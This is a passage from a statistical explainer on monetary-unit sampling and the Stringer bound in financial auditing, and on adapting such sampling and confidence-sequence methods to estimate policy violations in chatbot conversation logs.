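The auditor lists the invoices with a running total of their recorded amounts, so that each invoice covers a run of dollars as long as its own amount. Take an account of $5,000,000 from which the auditor wants 100 selections. Dividing the total by 100 gives the *sampling interval*, $50,000. The auditor picks a random starting dollar between 1 and 50,000 and then takes every 50,000th dollar after it. With a start of 18,200, the selected dollars are numbers 18,200, 68,200, 118,200 and so on up to 4,968,200. The first six invoices might look like this:

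| Invoice | Recorded amount | Running total | Selected dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,000 | $12,000 | None |
| 2 | $20,000 | $32,000 | 18,200 |
| 3 | $7,500 | $39,500 | None |
| 4 | $41,000 | $80,500 | 68,200 |
| 5 | $3,000 | $83,500 | None |
| 6 | $36,000 | $119,500 | 118,200 |

An auditor can't check a single dollar on its own, so they examine the whole of each invoice that contains a selected dollar, here invoices 2, 4 and 6. An invoice's chance of being selected is its recorded amount divided by the interval, so the $20,000 invoice had a 40 percent chance and the $3,000 invoice a 6 percent chance.

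An invoice of $50,000 or more always contains a selected dollar, because the selected dollars are $50,000 apart. Auditors examine such invoices separately and do not project their errors. In the example, no invoice is that large, so the 100 selected dollars lie in 100 different invoices.

Sampling invoices in proportion to their size is most efficient when errors grow with the recorded amount, which is only partly true of real accounts. Johnson, Leitch and Neter (1981), whose study of real audits the survey summarises, found that items with larger recorded amounts were more likely to be wrong, but the average size of the error did not seem to depend on the recorded amount.

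### Where the factor of 3.0 comes from

The auditor in the example chose the $50,000 interval because of the tolerable misstatement, which is $150,000. The calculation starts from a pessimistic assumption, that any dollar in error is entirely false. If a share p of the account's dollars are false, the auditor can expect 100 selections to include λ = 100 × p of them. When there are many selections and p is small, the number of false dollars in the sample closely follows the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. It gives the chance of finding exactly k of them:

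P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

For k = 0 this is e^(−λ). The auditor wants to know how large λ could be if the sample contains no errors. Setting e^(−λ) equal to 0.05 gives λ = ln 20 = 2.996, which auditors round to 3.0. If λ were any larger, a sample without errors would occur less than 5 percent of the time. Each selected dollar stands for one interval of the account, so the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the total overstatement is no more than 3.0 × the interval. A limit of $150,000 therefore requires an interval of $50,000, which means 100 selections.

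The PCAOB's example of 60 items and a tolerable failure rate of 5 percent is based on the same number, since 60 × 0.05 is 3.0. The Poisson factor slightly overstates the limit, which the exact binomial calculation puts at 2.95 percent of the account, or about $147,600.

If the sample does contain errors, the auditor looks for the value of λ at which the chance of finding that many or fewer is 5 percent. With one error, the equation is e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.05, and λ is 4.74. Auditors take the factors from a table and usually round them up:

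| Errors found | 95% factor | Increase over the line above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | |
| 1 | 4.75 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 1.55 |
| 3 | 7.76 | 1.46 |

### One overstated invoice

Suppose the auditor finds that 99 of the 100 invoices are correct, but that the customer on the $20,000 invoice owes only $15,000. The $5,000 overstatement is 25 percent of the invoice's recorded amount, a share called the taint. The selected dollar in that invoice represents $50,000 of the account, so the projected error is 25 percent of $50,000, or $12,500. Dividing the $5,000 error by the invoice's 40 percent chance of selection gives the same figure. A $500 overstatement on a $2,000 invoice would also give a projected error of $12,500, because that invoice's chance of selection would be only 4 percent.

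The projection is far below the tolerable $150,000, but the auditor also needs an upper limit. Using the factor for one error would give 4.75 × $50,000 = $237,500, which treats the invoice as entirely false. The *Stringer bound* gives credit for the error being partial:

upper limit = interval × [F₀ + (F₁ − F₀) × t₁ + (F₂ − F₁) × t₂ + … ]

F₀, F₁ and F₂ are the factors for zero, one and two errors, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the taints, starting with the largest. The sum has one term for each error found. Putting the largest taint first makes the limit as high as possible, since the increases in the factor get smaller. In the example, the limit is:

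$50,000 × (3.00 + 1.75 × 0.25) = $171,875

This is about $171,900, which exceeds $150,000, so the sample does not support the account. The total includes the $150,000 allowance the auditor would have made with no errors, the $12,500 projection, and an extra $9,375 because the auditor might have found one error where several were likely. *Statistical Modelling and Inference for Financial Auditing* (Bimpeh, 2006) gives the formula with exact binomial limits instead of the Poisson factors. That version gives about $169,000 and the same conclusion.

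The auditor's plan allowed for no errors, because with an interval of $50,000 the upper limit on misstatement equals the tolerable misstatement even if the sample contains no errors. With 115 selections, the plan could have allowed for one taint of 25 percent. Goodfellow, Loebbecke and Neter criticised the practice of planning for no errors in 1974, according to the National Academies bibliography.

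The auditor can't simply add 15 selections now and repeat the calculation. Adding items until the limit is low enough gives the auditor several chances to pass a bad account, so the 95 percent confidence level no longer holds. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) provides limits that remain valid however often the auditor checks them. These limits also use the fact that the total overstatement can't exceed the errors already found plus the full recorded amount of everything not yet examined.

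### Why methods based on the normal distribution failed

Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells began looking for practical sampling methods in the late 1950s. He developed the bound with Frederick Stephan of Princeton University and presented it to the American Statistical Association in 1963. A. van Heerden had devised a similar procedure by 1961, but American accountants were slow to hear of it.

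The usual way to set an upper limit is to add a multiple of the standard error to the estimate, assuming that estimates are normally distributed. For the sample with one overstated invoice, this would give a 95 percent upper limit of about $33,000, and the auditor would accept the account. If the sample had contained no errors, both the standard error and the limit would have been zero.

Auditors could avoid a zero standard error by ignoring the recorded amounts. They would average the correct amounts of the sampled invoices and multiply by the number of invoices in the account. The estimate would depend on which invoices were sampled, even if every one was correct. Stringer objected that for an auditor "all samples which include no errors should result in identical evaluations".

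Neter and Loebbecke (1975) tested both approaches on four populations built from real audits, and *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* reports their results. With simple random samples of 100 items, the method that ignored recorded amounts typically missed the true total by 18 to 36 percent, which would be at least $900,000 on a $5,000,000 account. Projecting the average error was far more precise, but when 0.5 percent of items contained errors, its 95.4 percent confidence intervals contained the true total only 21 to 31 percent of the time. This is mainly because about 61 percent of such samples contain no errors, so the interval has no width.

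Selecting dollars instead of items did not solve the problem if the auditor still relied on the normal distribution. Frost and Tamura (1987) calculated how often the true error would exceed the upper limit, which should happen 2.5 percent of the time. With 1 percent of items overstated, it would happen 48.5 percent of the time for samples of 100 and still 14.4 percent of the time for samples of 800.

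### How conservative the Stringer bound is

A bound is *conservative* if it is right more often than its stated confidence requires. In many simulations, the Stringer bound has met its stated confidence, and it has often exceeded it by a wide margin. A conservative bound leads to more incorrect rejections, which may even cause a client to adjust a correct balance.

Two accounts, each overstated by $150,000, show where the caution comes from. The auditor uses the plan with 100 selections for both. In one account, 3 percent of the dollars are entirely false. About 4.8 percent of the time, the sample will contain no errors and the auditor will wrongly accept the account, which is close to the intended risk. In the other account, 12 percent of the dollars are in invoices overstated by a quarter of their recorded value. The auditor will again accept the account only if the sample contains no errors,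 which happens about three times in a million.

With this plan, the auditor also rejects many accounts that are nearly correct. If 1 percent of the dollars are in invoices overstated by a quarter, the total error is $12,500, yet the auditor has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of these invoices and failing to support the account. Neter, Johnson and Leitch (1985) found errors in a median of 4 percent of dollars in accounts receivable, the amounts that customers owe. Their data came from an accounting firm that had chosen data sets with many errors, so the typical rate is probably lower. Still, planning for no errors makes sense only if the auditor has good reason to expect very few.

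According to the 1989 survey, nobody had explained the Stringer formula satisfactorily, even intuitively. Bimpeh later rewrote it in a form that is easier to understand. For any level of taint, the auditor can set an upper limit on the share of dollars with a taint above that level. In the invoice example, no selected dollar had a taint above 25 percent, so the limit for every level from 25 to 100 percent is 3.00 percent of the dollars. For levels below 25 percent, one selected dollar had a higher taint, so the limit is 4.75 percent. Averaging the limits over all levels gives 0.75 × 3.00 + 0.25 × 4.75 = 3.44 percent of the account, which is the Stringer bound.

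This form also shows why the bound is hard to prove. Each separate limit has 95 percent confidence, but the chance that all hold together is lower. Bimpeh calculated that chance, which is the Stringer bound's guaranteed minimum confidence. It stays above 95 percent for samples of up to 11 and falls to 90.6 percent for samples of 20. The true confidence may be much higher, because the average can be correct even when some of the limits are wrong.

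For very large samples, Bickel (1992) showed that the Stringer bound usually exceeds its stated confidence, and Pap and van Zuijlen (1996) showed that it reaches at least the stated level whenever that level is 50 percent or more. Neither result proves that the bound is reliable for a sample of 100. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (2021) still listed it among the bounds that work well in practice but lack a proof. The evidence at the sample sizes auditors use therefore comes from simulations, whose results all agree but can't cover every possible account.

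An important exception is when every error is total. All taints are then 0 or 100 percent, and the Stringer bound becomes the ordinary exact limit for a proportion, whose confidence level is proven. This is useful for chat logs, where reviewers make a yes-or-no judgement.

### Other ways to set the limit

Statisticians have proposed many replacements, mostly to reduce incorrect rejection. The table applies several of them to the same sample, which has 99 correct invoices and one with a taint of 25 percent.

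| Method | 95% upper limit | Below $150,000? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | $33,000 | Yes | Much too low when errors are rare |
| Moment bound | $78,000 | Yes | Sometimes falls short of its stated confidence |
| Cox–Snell bound | $91,000 | Yes | Depends on the auditor's prior beliefs |
| Multinomial bound | $149,400 | Barely | No proof of its stated confidence |
| Gaffke bound | $161,500 | No | Proof requires independent selections |
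| Cell bound | $162,500 | No | Can be far too high when errors are small |
| Stringer bound | $171,900 | No | Often too high |

Fienberg, Neter and Leitch introduced the *multinomial bound* in 1977. They sorted taints into 101 classes, from 0 to 100 cents in the dollar, and looked for the largest total error that would still produce a sample no worse than the observed one at least 5 percent of the time. A sample is no worse if it has no more errors than the auditor found and none of them is larger. In the invoice example, the worst case has about 2.9 percent of dollars entirely false and another 0.3 percent overstated by a quarter. The bound was considerably lower than Stringer's in tests, and Plante, Neter and Leitch (1985) found that its actual confidence was close to 95 percent. But it was hard to compute, and in 1978 its inventors could handle at most seven errors on a large computer.

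*Towards Automated Confidence Bound Provers and Searchers* (Phan and Learned-Miller, 2026) traces a family of bounds back to that 1977 paper. It proves that if the statistician ranks all possible samples from mild to severe in advance, such a bound is valid and is the tightest one for that ranking. The proof does not cover the auditors' version, because that version has no complete ranking. For example, it doesn't specify whether one taint of 50 percent is worse than two of 10 percent.

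The *cell bound* (Leslie, Teitlebaum and Anderson, 1979) was meant for auditors who draw a random dollar within each interval. For a single taint of 25 percent, it adds 0.25 to the factor of 3.0 and leaves out the extra allowance, which gives 3.25 × $50,000. Dworin and Grimlund's *moment bound* (1984) fits a flexible curve to the likely values of the average taint. It gives a much lower limit and can handle understatements, but it includes an invented extra taint whose formula has no statistical justification. In simulations, it occasionally failed to reach the stated confidence.

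The method in Cox and Snell (1979) lets the auditor combine the sample with what earlier audits suggest about errors. The table uses a recommended setting, in which the auditor expects 10 percent of dollars to be in error, with an average taint of 40 percent. With no errors in the sample, this setting gives a limit of about $59,000. The savings come largely from assuming that errors are usually partial, and an auditor who is wrong about that may accept a bad account.

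Gaffke proposed a bound in 2005, which Vlassis and Thomas first proved in 2026. The auditor adds one imaginary taint of 100 percent to the 100 real ones and averages all 101 with random weights. The limit is the value that this average stays below in 95 percent of random weightings. In *Exact, narrow and fast*, Abraham (2026) compared the bound's two-sided version with eight other published intervals on samples of up to 30. It was the shortest of those that kept their stated confidence. In *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means*, Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026) show that for large samples this interval is as narrow as the normal interval, and that it can be improved slightly, but not enough to matter in typical use.

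The choice of method decides the outcome in the invoice example. The multinomial bound is below $150,000 with exact probabilities but rises to about $151,700 with Poisson factors. An auditor should therefore choose the method before seeing the sample. Gaffke's bound seems the best choice in the table because it is lower than Stringer's in the example and has a proof. It still exceeds $150,000, so the auditor has good reason not to accept the account on this sample alone. No method will be best for every sample. *On the admissibility of bounds on the mean* (Learned-Miller and Bissias, 2025) proves that, except in trivial cases, no valid lower limit beats all others everywhere for data with a fixed set of possible values.

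### What the method needs

Monetary-unit sampling requires three things of an account. Every item must have a recorded amount, which sets its chance of selection. The total must be known, because the auditor uses it to calculate the sampling interval and to convert a rate per dollar into a sum of money. An overstatement must not exceed the item's recorded amount, so that no taint is above 100 percent. If taints could reach 200 percent, the limit in the example for a sample without errors would be $300,000 instead of $150,000.

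In many receivable accounts, a noticeable share of the errors have a taint of 100 percent. This can happen when a customer has paid in full and nobody has recorded the payment. Assuming a lower maximum taint would allow a wider interval and fewer selections, but the assumption would be wrong for these accounts.

The calculations also treat the selected dollars as independent draws, even though one random start fixes all 100 of them. This matters little if the order of the invoices is unrelated to their errors. If errors recur in a regular pattern, the auditor can shuffle the list before sampling or draw a separate random dollar within each interval.

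### Understated and missing invoices

The method is poor at detecting understatements because an invoice recorded at too low an amount is also less likely to be selected. In the example, a $10,000 invoice recorded as $100 has a 0.2 percent chance of selection, while a $100 invoice recorded as $10,000 has a 20 percent chance.

If the understated invoice does enter the sample, the result is almost unusable. The error is $9,900 on a recorded amount of $100, a taint of minus 9,900 percent, so the projected understatement is $4,950,000, nearly the size of the whole account. Over many samples the projections average out to the correct $9,900, but nearly every sample gives zero and a few give a figure that is far too large. The Stringer bound can't be used here because it assumes that taints lie between 0 and 100 percent. An auditor who knows the largest possible understatement can extend the multinomial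 bound to allow for it, but this doesn't make small recorded amounts any more likely to be selected.

Monetary-unit sampling can never select an invoice recorded at zero, because it has no dollars, so auditors have to examine such items separately. Stratified sampling would give the $100 invoice a better chance, because the auditor can choose how many small items to draw. Neither method can select an invoice that nobody recorded.

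How much this matters depends on the account. In the studies that Bimpeh reviews, errors in accounts receivable were mostly overstatements, which suits the method. Inventory errors were overstatements about as often as understatements. Errors in accounts payable (the amounts a company owes) tended to be understatements. An auditor who relied on monetary-unit sampling there would be least likely to select the items with the most serious errors.

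## What could replace the recorded amount in a chat log

In monetary-unit sampling, an invoice's recorded amount sets its chance of selection and limits how much it can be overstated, and the recorded amounts add up to a known total. To use this method, a chat company needs another *size measure*, a known number for each conversation that sets its chance of selection.

### Dividing by the chance of selection

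The size measure doesn't have to be the thing the company wants to estimate. Reviewers could draw conversations in proportion to their length and still estimate the number of violations, as long as the company divides each result by the conversation's chance of selection:

estimated total = sum of y / π over the reviewed conversations

Here y is 1 for a violation and 0 for anything else, and π is the inclusion probability. A violation with a 1 in 50 chance of selection counts as 50 if it enters the sample and as zero if it doesn't, so on average it counts as one. Statisticians call this *inverse-probability weighting*. The stratified estimate in the example week and the auditor's projection from a selected invoice both use it. The company can also use a severity rating for y and estimate total severity from the same reviews.

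The company has to know each conversation's chance of being selected. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a study of risk factors for psychological harm in chatbot conversations, one person labelled 644 responses. Because the risk factors were rare, the researchers targeted the sample instead of drawing it uniformly. An LLM agreed with the person on 92.4 percent of the labels, but the researchers warn that this figure describes the targeted sample, not accuracy across all responses. Researchers who know the selection chances can correct such a figure.

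Weighting removes the bias of an uneven sample, but an estimate from a badly designed sample will still be imprecise. The estimate is least precise when some violations are assigned a very small size, because they rarely enter the sample and get very large weights when they do.

### Five possible size measures

| Size measure | Known before review? | Limits the possible harm? | Total it estimates most directly |
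|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | Yes | No | Tokens in violating conversations |
| People reached | Yes, but nearly always one | No | Views of violating content |
| Actions taken through tools | If the company logs them all | Only where permissions cap the damage | Actions in violating conversations |
| Severity ceiling for the topic | If software identifies the topic correctly | Yes, if the topic and ceiling are right | Violations weighted by severity |
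| Classifier's risk score | Yes | No | None, since the scores only add up to a prediction |

Companies routinely count tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. But if conversations were sampled in proportion to their token counts, a 30,000-token story would be 100 times as likely to be chosen as a 300-token answer that explains how to make a poison, though the answer could do far more harm. Long conversations also take longer to read. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026), which evaluates software that redacts racial and personal details for charging decisions, gave documents of under 250 words a 3.8 percent chance of human review and longer ones a 0.7 percent chance, and corrected for the difference in its analysis. A chat company could do the same to save reviewers' time.

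The number of people reached works well for public posts. Facebook (2019) samples posts in proportion to their views to estimate the share of views that went to violating content. A private chat usually has one reader, so nearly every conversation would have the same chance of selection, which is close to simple random sampling. A chat with one reader can also harm many people, because the user may send a fraudulent email drafted in it to thousands.

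Counting the actions in each conversation suits agents, which are models that can run code, send messages or buy things. The company would have to add one to every count, because a conversation with no actions would otherwise have size zero and, like an invoice recorded at zero, could never enter the sample. The number of actions doesn't limit the harm, since a single command can delete a database, but an agent's permissions sometimes do. If an agent can spend at most $200, an unauthorised purchase can't exceed $200, so the spending limit works like a recorded amount for that one kind of harm.

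Monetary-unit sampling needs an upper bound on each item's error, but the bound doesn't have to be in money. Election auditors have already used a more general one. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (Hall, Miratrix and colleagues, 2009) describes drawing batches of ballots in proportion to the largest error each batch could contain, and treats an account's reported dollar value as the same kind of bound. *Risk-Limiting Audits by Stratified Union-Intersection Tests of Elections (SUITE)* (2018) defines taint as the error divided by its upper bound, so taint can't be more than 1.

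A chat company could set such a bound for each topic. Suppose it sets a bound of 100 severity points for conversations about weapons and 1 for all others, and that 10,000 of the 999,800 conversations outside group A are about weapons. The bounds add up to 1,989,800 points, so 1,800 draws give a sampling interval of about 1,105. If reviewers found no violations, the 95 percent upper limit would be 3.0 times the interval, or about 3,300 points, which is equivalent to 33 weapons violations of maximum severity. With a simple random sample of 1,800 and no violations found, the 95 percent upper limit would be about 1,670 violations, all of which could be about weapons.

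The hard part is choosing the ceilings and assigning the topics. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) defined total impact as views of violating content multiplied by the impact of each view, but acknowledged that the company could not compare the impact of different harms numerically. Meta, Facebook's parent company, ranks content for human review by severity, how quickly people are sharing it, and how likely it is to break the rules. Ranking helps reviewers catch violations without putting a number on severity, but it does not give each item a probability of being selected.

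If software mistakes a weapons conversation for chemistry homework, it gives the conversation a ceiling of 1 when the harm may be 100, and the upper limit no longer holds. Hall and colleagues discuss a similar weakness in a New Jersey law that let election auditors assume that no more than 20 percent of the votes in any district had been miscounted. If that assumption is wrong, a few districts could contain enough errors to change the result, and a sample would easily miss them.

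### Sampling by risk score

The classifier's risk score could replace the recorded amount, since it is the company's best guess at where the violations are and every conversation already has one. If the scores were exactly proportional to the harm in each conversation, any sample would give the correct total. But a violation the classifier missed has a low score and is therefore unlikely to be selected, just as an understated invoice is unlikely to be selected because its recorded amount is low.

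Suppose that in the example week every conversation in group B scores 0.5, every one in group C 0.05, and every one in group D 0.001. These scores are higher than the true violation rates (30, 1 and 0.02 percent), but they rank the groups correctly. They add up to 4,900 in group B, 4,500 in group C and 900 in group D, for a total of 10,300. Of 1,800 draws, about 856 would fall in group B, 786 in group C and 157 in group D.

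The sampling interval is 10,300 / 1,800, or 5.72. Each violation found adds the interval divided by the conversation's score to the estimate. That is about 11 in group B, 114 in group C and 5,700 in group D. Reviewers would find a violation in group D in about 3 percent of weeks, and a single one would add more than the true total for all three groups, 4,020. The estimate is right on average, but its standard error is about 1,075, compared with 617 under Neyman allocation.

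In the other 97 percent of weeks, the company would see no sign of a problem. The estimate would average 3,840, and the standard error calculated from the sample would be only about 355. If users discovered a way around the classifier and added 1,000 violations to group D, reviewers would still find none of that group's violations in about 81 percent of weeks, compared with 32 percent under the Neyman plan.

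This design catches more violations than the Neyman plan, about 265 compared with 99. But a stratified plan that gives half the reviews to group B and divides the rest by Neyman's rule catches 274, with a standard error of 738. Sampling by raw score catches fewer violations than this stratified plan and has a larger standard error.

The problem is even worse for the auditor's upper limit. A violation with a score of 0.001 has a taint of 100,000 percent, because the error is 1 and the "recorded amount" is 0.001. To allow for such violations, the company would have to multiply the usual limit by 1,000. A sample with no violations would then give an upper limit of about 17,000 violations, ten times the limit from a simple random sample of the same size.

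### Pinterest's sampling design

Pinterest uses risk scores in this way every day, with several safeguards. Dobi and colleagues give each item a weight:

weight = views^ν × (score^γ + ε)

The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and scores affect selection. When γ is zero, the score has no effect. The small constant ε ensures that every item can be selected. An item without a score gets a substitute, such as the day's median score.

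To draw the sample from a stream of many millions of items, the system gives each item a random number U between 0 and 1, calculates −log(U) / weight, and keeps the items with the smallest results. Heavier items tend to get smaller results. The system can do this in a single pass, storing only the items currently in the sample. It then estimates the violating share of views by dividing the weighted sum of views of violating items by the weighted sum of all views.

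Very uneven weights can leave an estimate dependent on a few items, so Pinterest's dashboards also show the *effective sample size*:

effective sample size = (sum of a)² / (sum of a²)

Here a is an item's views divided by its chance of being drawn. If every a is equal, the effective sample size is the number of items in the sample. If one item's a is much larger than all the others combined, the effective sample size is close to 1.

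Dobi and colleagues tested the design on a simulated population of 300,000 items, about 0.5 percent of them violations, drawing samples of 10,000 and repeating each test 500 times. Raising γ from 0 to 1 made the 95 percent interval about 46 percent narrower, because violations rose from 0.5 to 1.9 percent of the sample. Raising γ to 2 narrowed the interval by about another 15 percent, but the effective sample size fell to 8 percent of the actual size. With γ at 4, violations made up a fifth of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with γ at 1. They recommend using the smallest γ that yields enough violations.

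They also made the simulated scores worse at separating violations from harmless items. The estimates stayed within 0.3 percent of the truth on average, but the intervals became 27 percent wider when the scores were moderately degraded and 63 percent wider when they were severely degraded. The effective sample size hardly changed, so monitoring it would not have revealed the problem. The number of violations in the sample fell, and Pinterest also monitors that number.

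In a year of real use, adding the score to the weights made the share of violations in the samples 6 to 11.4 times as large, depending on the policy. Pinterest keeps the rates confidential, so outsiders can't check how precise its estimates are. Using an LLM lets Pinterest label 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each of three policies it describes, but reweighting can't correct the LLM's mistakes. An effective sample size of a tenth of the actual one is a bigger problem for a company with 2,000 human reviews a week. In the example week, sampling by raw score gives an effective sample size of about 194 out of 1,800.

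### Making the score safer to use

A floor can guarantee an unbiased estimate and still be too low to be useful. Pinterest's simulation set ε at one millionth, so an item with a score near zero would almost never enter the sample. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) proposes blending score-based sampling with uniform sampling, which gives a much higher floor. The method uses past or early results to estimate how wrong the model's predictions are, then chooses the blend with the lowest expected variance. To allow for errors in those estimates, it can instead choose the blend with the lowest variance in the worst plausible case.

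They tested this on a survey of American voters, using a deliberately undertrained model to predict who approved of a presidential candidate. Sampling the people whose predictions seemed least certain gave noisier results than sampling at random, because a few people had an extremely small chance of being selected. A blend of the two methods did better than either. In theory, with enough data and good estimates of the model's errors, the best blend is never worse than either method alone.

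Another remedy is to use the square root of the score. Under Neyman's rule, each group's sampling rate is proportional to its standard deviation, which is close to the square root of the violation rate when violations are rare. Group B's score is 500 times group D's, but its square root is only about 22 times as large. The table applies both remedies to the example week, assuming the company fixes the number of reviews in each group in advance.

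| Design | Reviews in B, C and D | Standard error | Violations caught | Added by one violation in D | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 856, 786, 157 | 1,075 | 265 | 5,700 | 194 |
| Square root of score | 225, 652, 923 | 623 | 74 | 975 | 1,122 |
| Half risk score, half uniform | 437, 474, 889 | 630 | 136 | 1,013 | 1,076 |
| Neyman allocation | 309, 616, 875 | 617 | 99 | 1,029 | 1,065 |

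The half-and-half blend looks like the best choice. It is almost as precise as Neyman allocation, catches more violations, and doesn't require knowing the true violation rates. The square root works well only because these scores are roughly proportional to those rates. In Pinterest's simulation, harmless items had an average score of 0.2 even though violations were rare, so the true rate fell much faster than the score. Exponents between 1 and 2 therefore worked better than one half. A company would have to check its own scores against past reviews before choosing an exponent.

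### Stopping early

All these designs fix the number of reviews in advance. A company might prefer to check the results as they arrive and stop once the answer is clear, so that reviewers can spend the rest of the week on flagged conversations. Ordinary intervals don't stay valid when they are checked repeatedly. In 100 simulated audits with random sampling, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026, *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*) calculated a 95.5 percent interval every 25 reviews and stopped once it was narrow enough. The final interval contained the true value in 96 of the audits, but every interval calculated during the audit contained it in only 53.

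*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues) instead uses a *confidence sequence* to estimate the share of an account's money that is misstated. The auditor computes a new interval after each item, and there is at least a 95 percent chance that all the intervals contain the true share. The auditor can stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough.

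The method tests each possible value of that share by imagining a gambler who bets against it. The gambler starts with $1, and the odds are fair if the value is correct. After each item, the fortune changes as follows:

new fortune = old fortune × (1 + λ × (Z − μ))

Z is the item's misstated amount, as a share of the whole account, divided by the item's chance of selection. μ is what Z would average if the value under test were correct, and λ is the stake, which the gambler must choose before seeing the item. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 in a fair game is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore reject any value against which the gambler's fortune reaches $20, and the remaining values form the interval.

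Suppose an auditor is testing whether 3 percent of the dollars in a large account are entirely false and the rest correct. A gambler stakes everything on each sampled dollar being correct. At fair odds, each win multiplies the fortune by 1/0.97. After 99 correct dollars in a row, $1 has become $20.40, and the auditor can reject 3 percent. The ordinary calculation is nearly the same, giving a limit of 2.95 percent after 100 selections without an error. But this gambler would lose everything on one false dollar. A gambler who stakes half the fortune each time would survive a loss but would need 196 correct dollars in a row to reject 3 percent. The method of Shekhar and colleagues adjusts the stakes as results arrive. *Test Martingales for bounded random variables* (2021) had already applied similar bets to taints in financial audits.

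The guarantee holds however the auditor chooses the next item, as long as each item's chance of being drawn is known and the gambler can't end up in debt. Shekhar and colleagues consider drawing each item with probability proportional to its recorded amount, or to that amount multiplied by an AI system's prediction of the misstated fraction. If the predictions were perfect, the second method would remove all randomness from Z.

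In the simulations, a few large transactions were typically between ten and a thousand times the size of the small ones. The goal was an interval five percentage points wide with 95 percent confidence. Sampling by amount gave narrower intervals than uniform sampling in all four kinds of account tested, especially when only a fifth of the transactions were large. Without the extra limits implied by the amount still unexamined, uniform sampling required reviewing the entire account. When the AI predictions were within 10 percent of the truth for every item, using them to draw the sample reduced the number of reviews further. The accounts were invented, and those in the last experiment had only 200 transactions.

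A classifier's score for a conversation can't be as accurate as a recorded amount. The true value is 1 for a violation and 0 for a harmless conversation, so a score of 0.001 is a thousand times too low if the conversation is a violation and, as a ratio, infinitely too high if it is harmless. Shekhar and colleagues advise against using predictions to draw the sample unless there is a known limit on their error.

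### Using a score without trusting it

Their alternative is a *control variate*, a quantity with a known average that moves together with the quantity of interest. The company knows the average risk score of the whole log because the classifier has scored every conversation. If a random sample happens to have a higher average score than the log, it probably contains too many violations, so the company lowers its estimate:

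adjusted estimate = original estimate − b × (sample's average score − log's average score)

The company estimates b from earlier reviews. The adjustment removes much of the chance variation if the scores are closely related to violations, but has almost no effect if they are unrelated, because b is then near zero. In simulations by Shekhar and colleagues, predictions that closely tracked the errors greatly reduced the number of items the auditor had to examine, while poor predictions made little difference.

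In the example week, the best value of b would reduce the standard error of a simple random sample from 1,491 to about 1,324. The improvement is safe but small, because reviewers would still spend nine-tenths of their time on group D. Scores help far more when they also influence which conversations reviewers read.

### Later tests on real data

Lin and colleagues compared the two approaches with their own on four sets of labels whose correct answers they already knew. They counted the reviews needed to estimate the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points. The table gives the median over 100 runs, with a maximum of 5,000 reviews.

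| Method | Kenyan wildlife records | CIFAR-10N images | ReImageNet images | CleanCoNLL news text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shekhar and colleagues, draws by predicted chance of error | Over 5,000 | Over 5,000 | 1,671 | 1,575 |
| Shekhar and colleagues, random draws with a control variate | 2,016 | 2,404 | 2,631 | 233 |
| Lin and colleagues, random draws | 814 | 980 | 1,539 | 293 |
| Lin and colleagues, draws by predicted standard deviation | 603 | 790 | 1,394 | 281 |

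Drawing by the predicted chance of error did badly on the first two datasets. A label is either wrong or not, as with a violation, so this is the same mistake as sampling conversations by raw score. Lin and colleagues instead draw by group size times the predicted standard deviation, and make 30 percent of the draws at random. The control variate had the lowest median on the news text, but a quarter of its runs did not finish within 5,000 reviews.

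Most of the improvement came from making better use of predictions when calculating the interval, rather than from choosing better items. On the wildlife records, Lin and colleagues needed less than half as many reviews as the control-variate method, even with random draws. Choosing items by standard deviation saved a further 4 to 26 percent.

Those savings depended on sensible predictions. On the wildlife records, mild overconfidence reduced the saving over random sampling from 26 to 8 percent. With stronger overconfidence, the method needed 43 percent more reviews than random sampling, even though the predictions still ranked the groups correctly. When the researchers reversed the ranking for only the first 100 reviews, it needed 17 percent more. The guarantee still holds despite such mistakes, but a company with an overconfident classifier could need fewer reviews if it ignored the scores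 and sampled at random.

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, apply similar ideas to text that LLMs have already judged. As each item arrives, their system decides at random whether to send it to a person. The probability rises with the predicted uncertainty of the human label and never falls below a fixed minimum. On votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, the system needed about 870 human labels to get an interval ten percentage points wide, while the best existing method needed about 1,100. However, Wu and Nair (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, found that choosing each item based on earlier labels sometimes gave less precise results than simpler methods.

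A company that uses a confidence sequence still has to decide when to stop reviewing conversations. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), written for survey researchers, suggests stopping when the result is statistically significant, when the interval is narrow enough, or when both are true. For a chat log, a significant result would be an interval entirely above or below the tolerable number of violations. If the company also required a narrow interval, it would keep reviewing until it had a reasonably precise estimate of the total.

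The targets in these tests are much too loose for rare violations. An error of two percentage points in either direction would be about 20,000 violations in the example week. Early stopping also saves little when violations are very rare. To reject a violation rate of 0.1 percent in group D, or 900 violations, even the gambler who stakes everything would need 2,995 harmless conversations in a row, more than the company can review in a week.

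## Measuring what the classifier missed

A company that reads only flagged conversations can measure its classifier's *precision*, the share of flags that are violations, but not its recall. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, give the standard definitions, along with a third measure called *elusion*:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

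elusion = FN / (FN + TN)

For a chat log, TP is the number of flagged violations, FP the number of flagged but harmless conversations, FN the number of violations the classifier missed, and TN the number of harmless conversations it did not flag. In the example week, TP is 3,100, FP is 6,900 and FN is 1,080. If reviewers spend the whole budget on flagged conversations, they can estimate precision to within about two percentage points of the true 31 percent. They would get the same results if the classifier had missed 10,800 violations instead of 1,080, although its recall would be 22 percent instead of 74.

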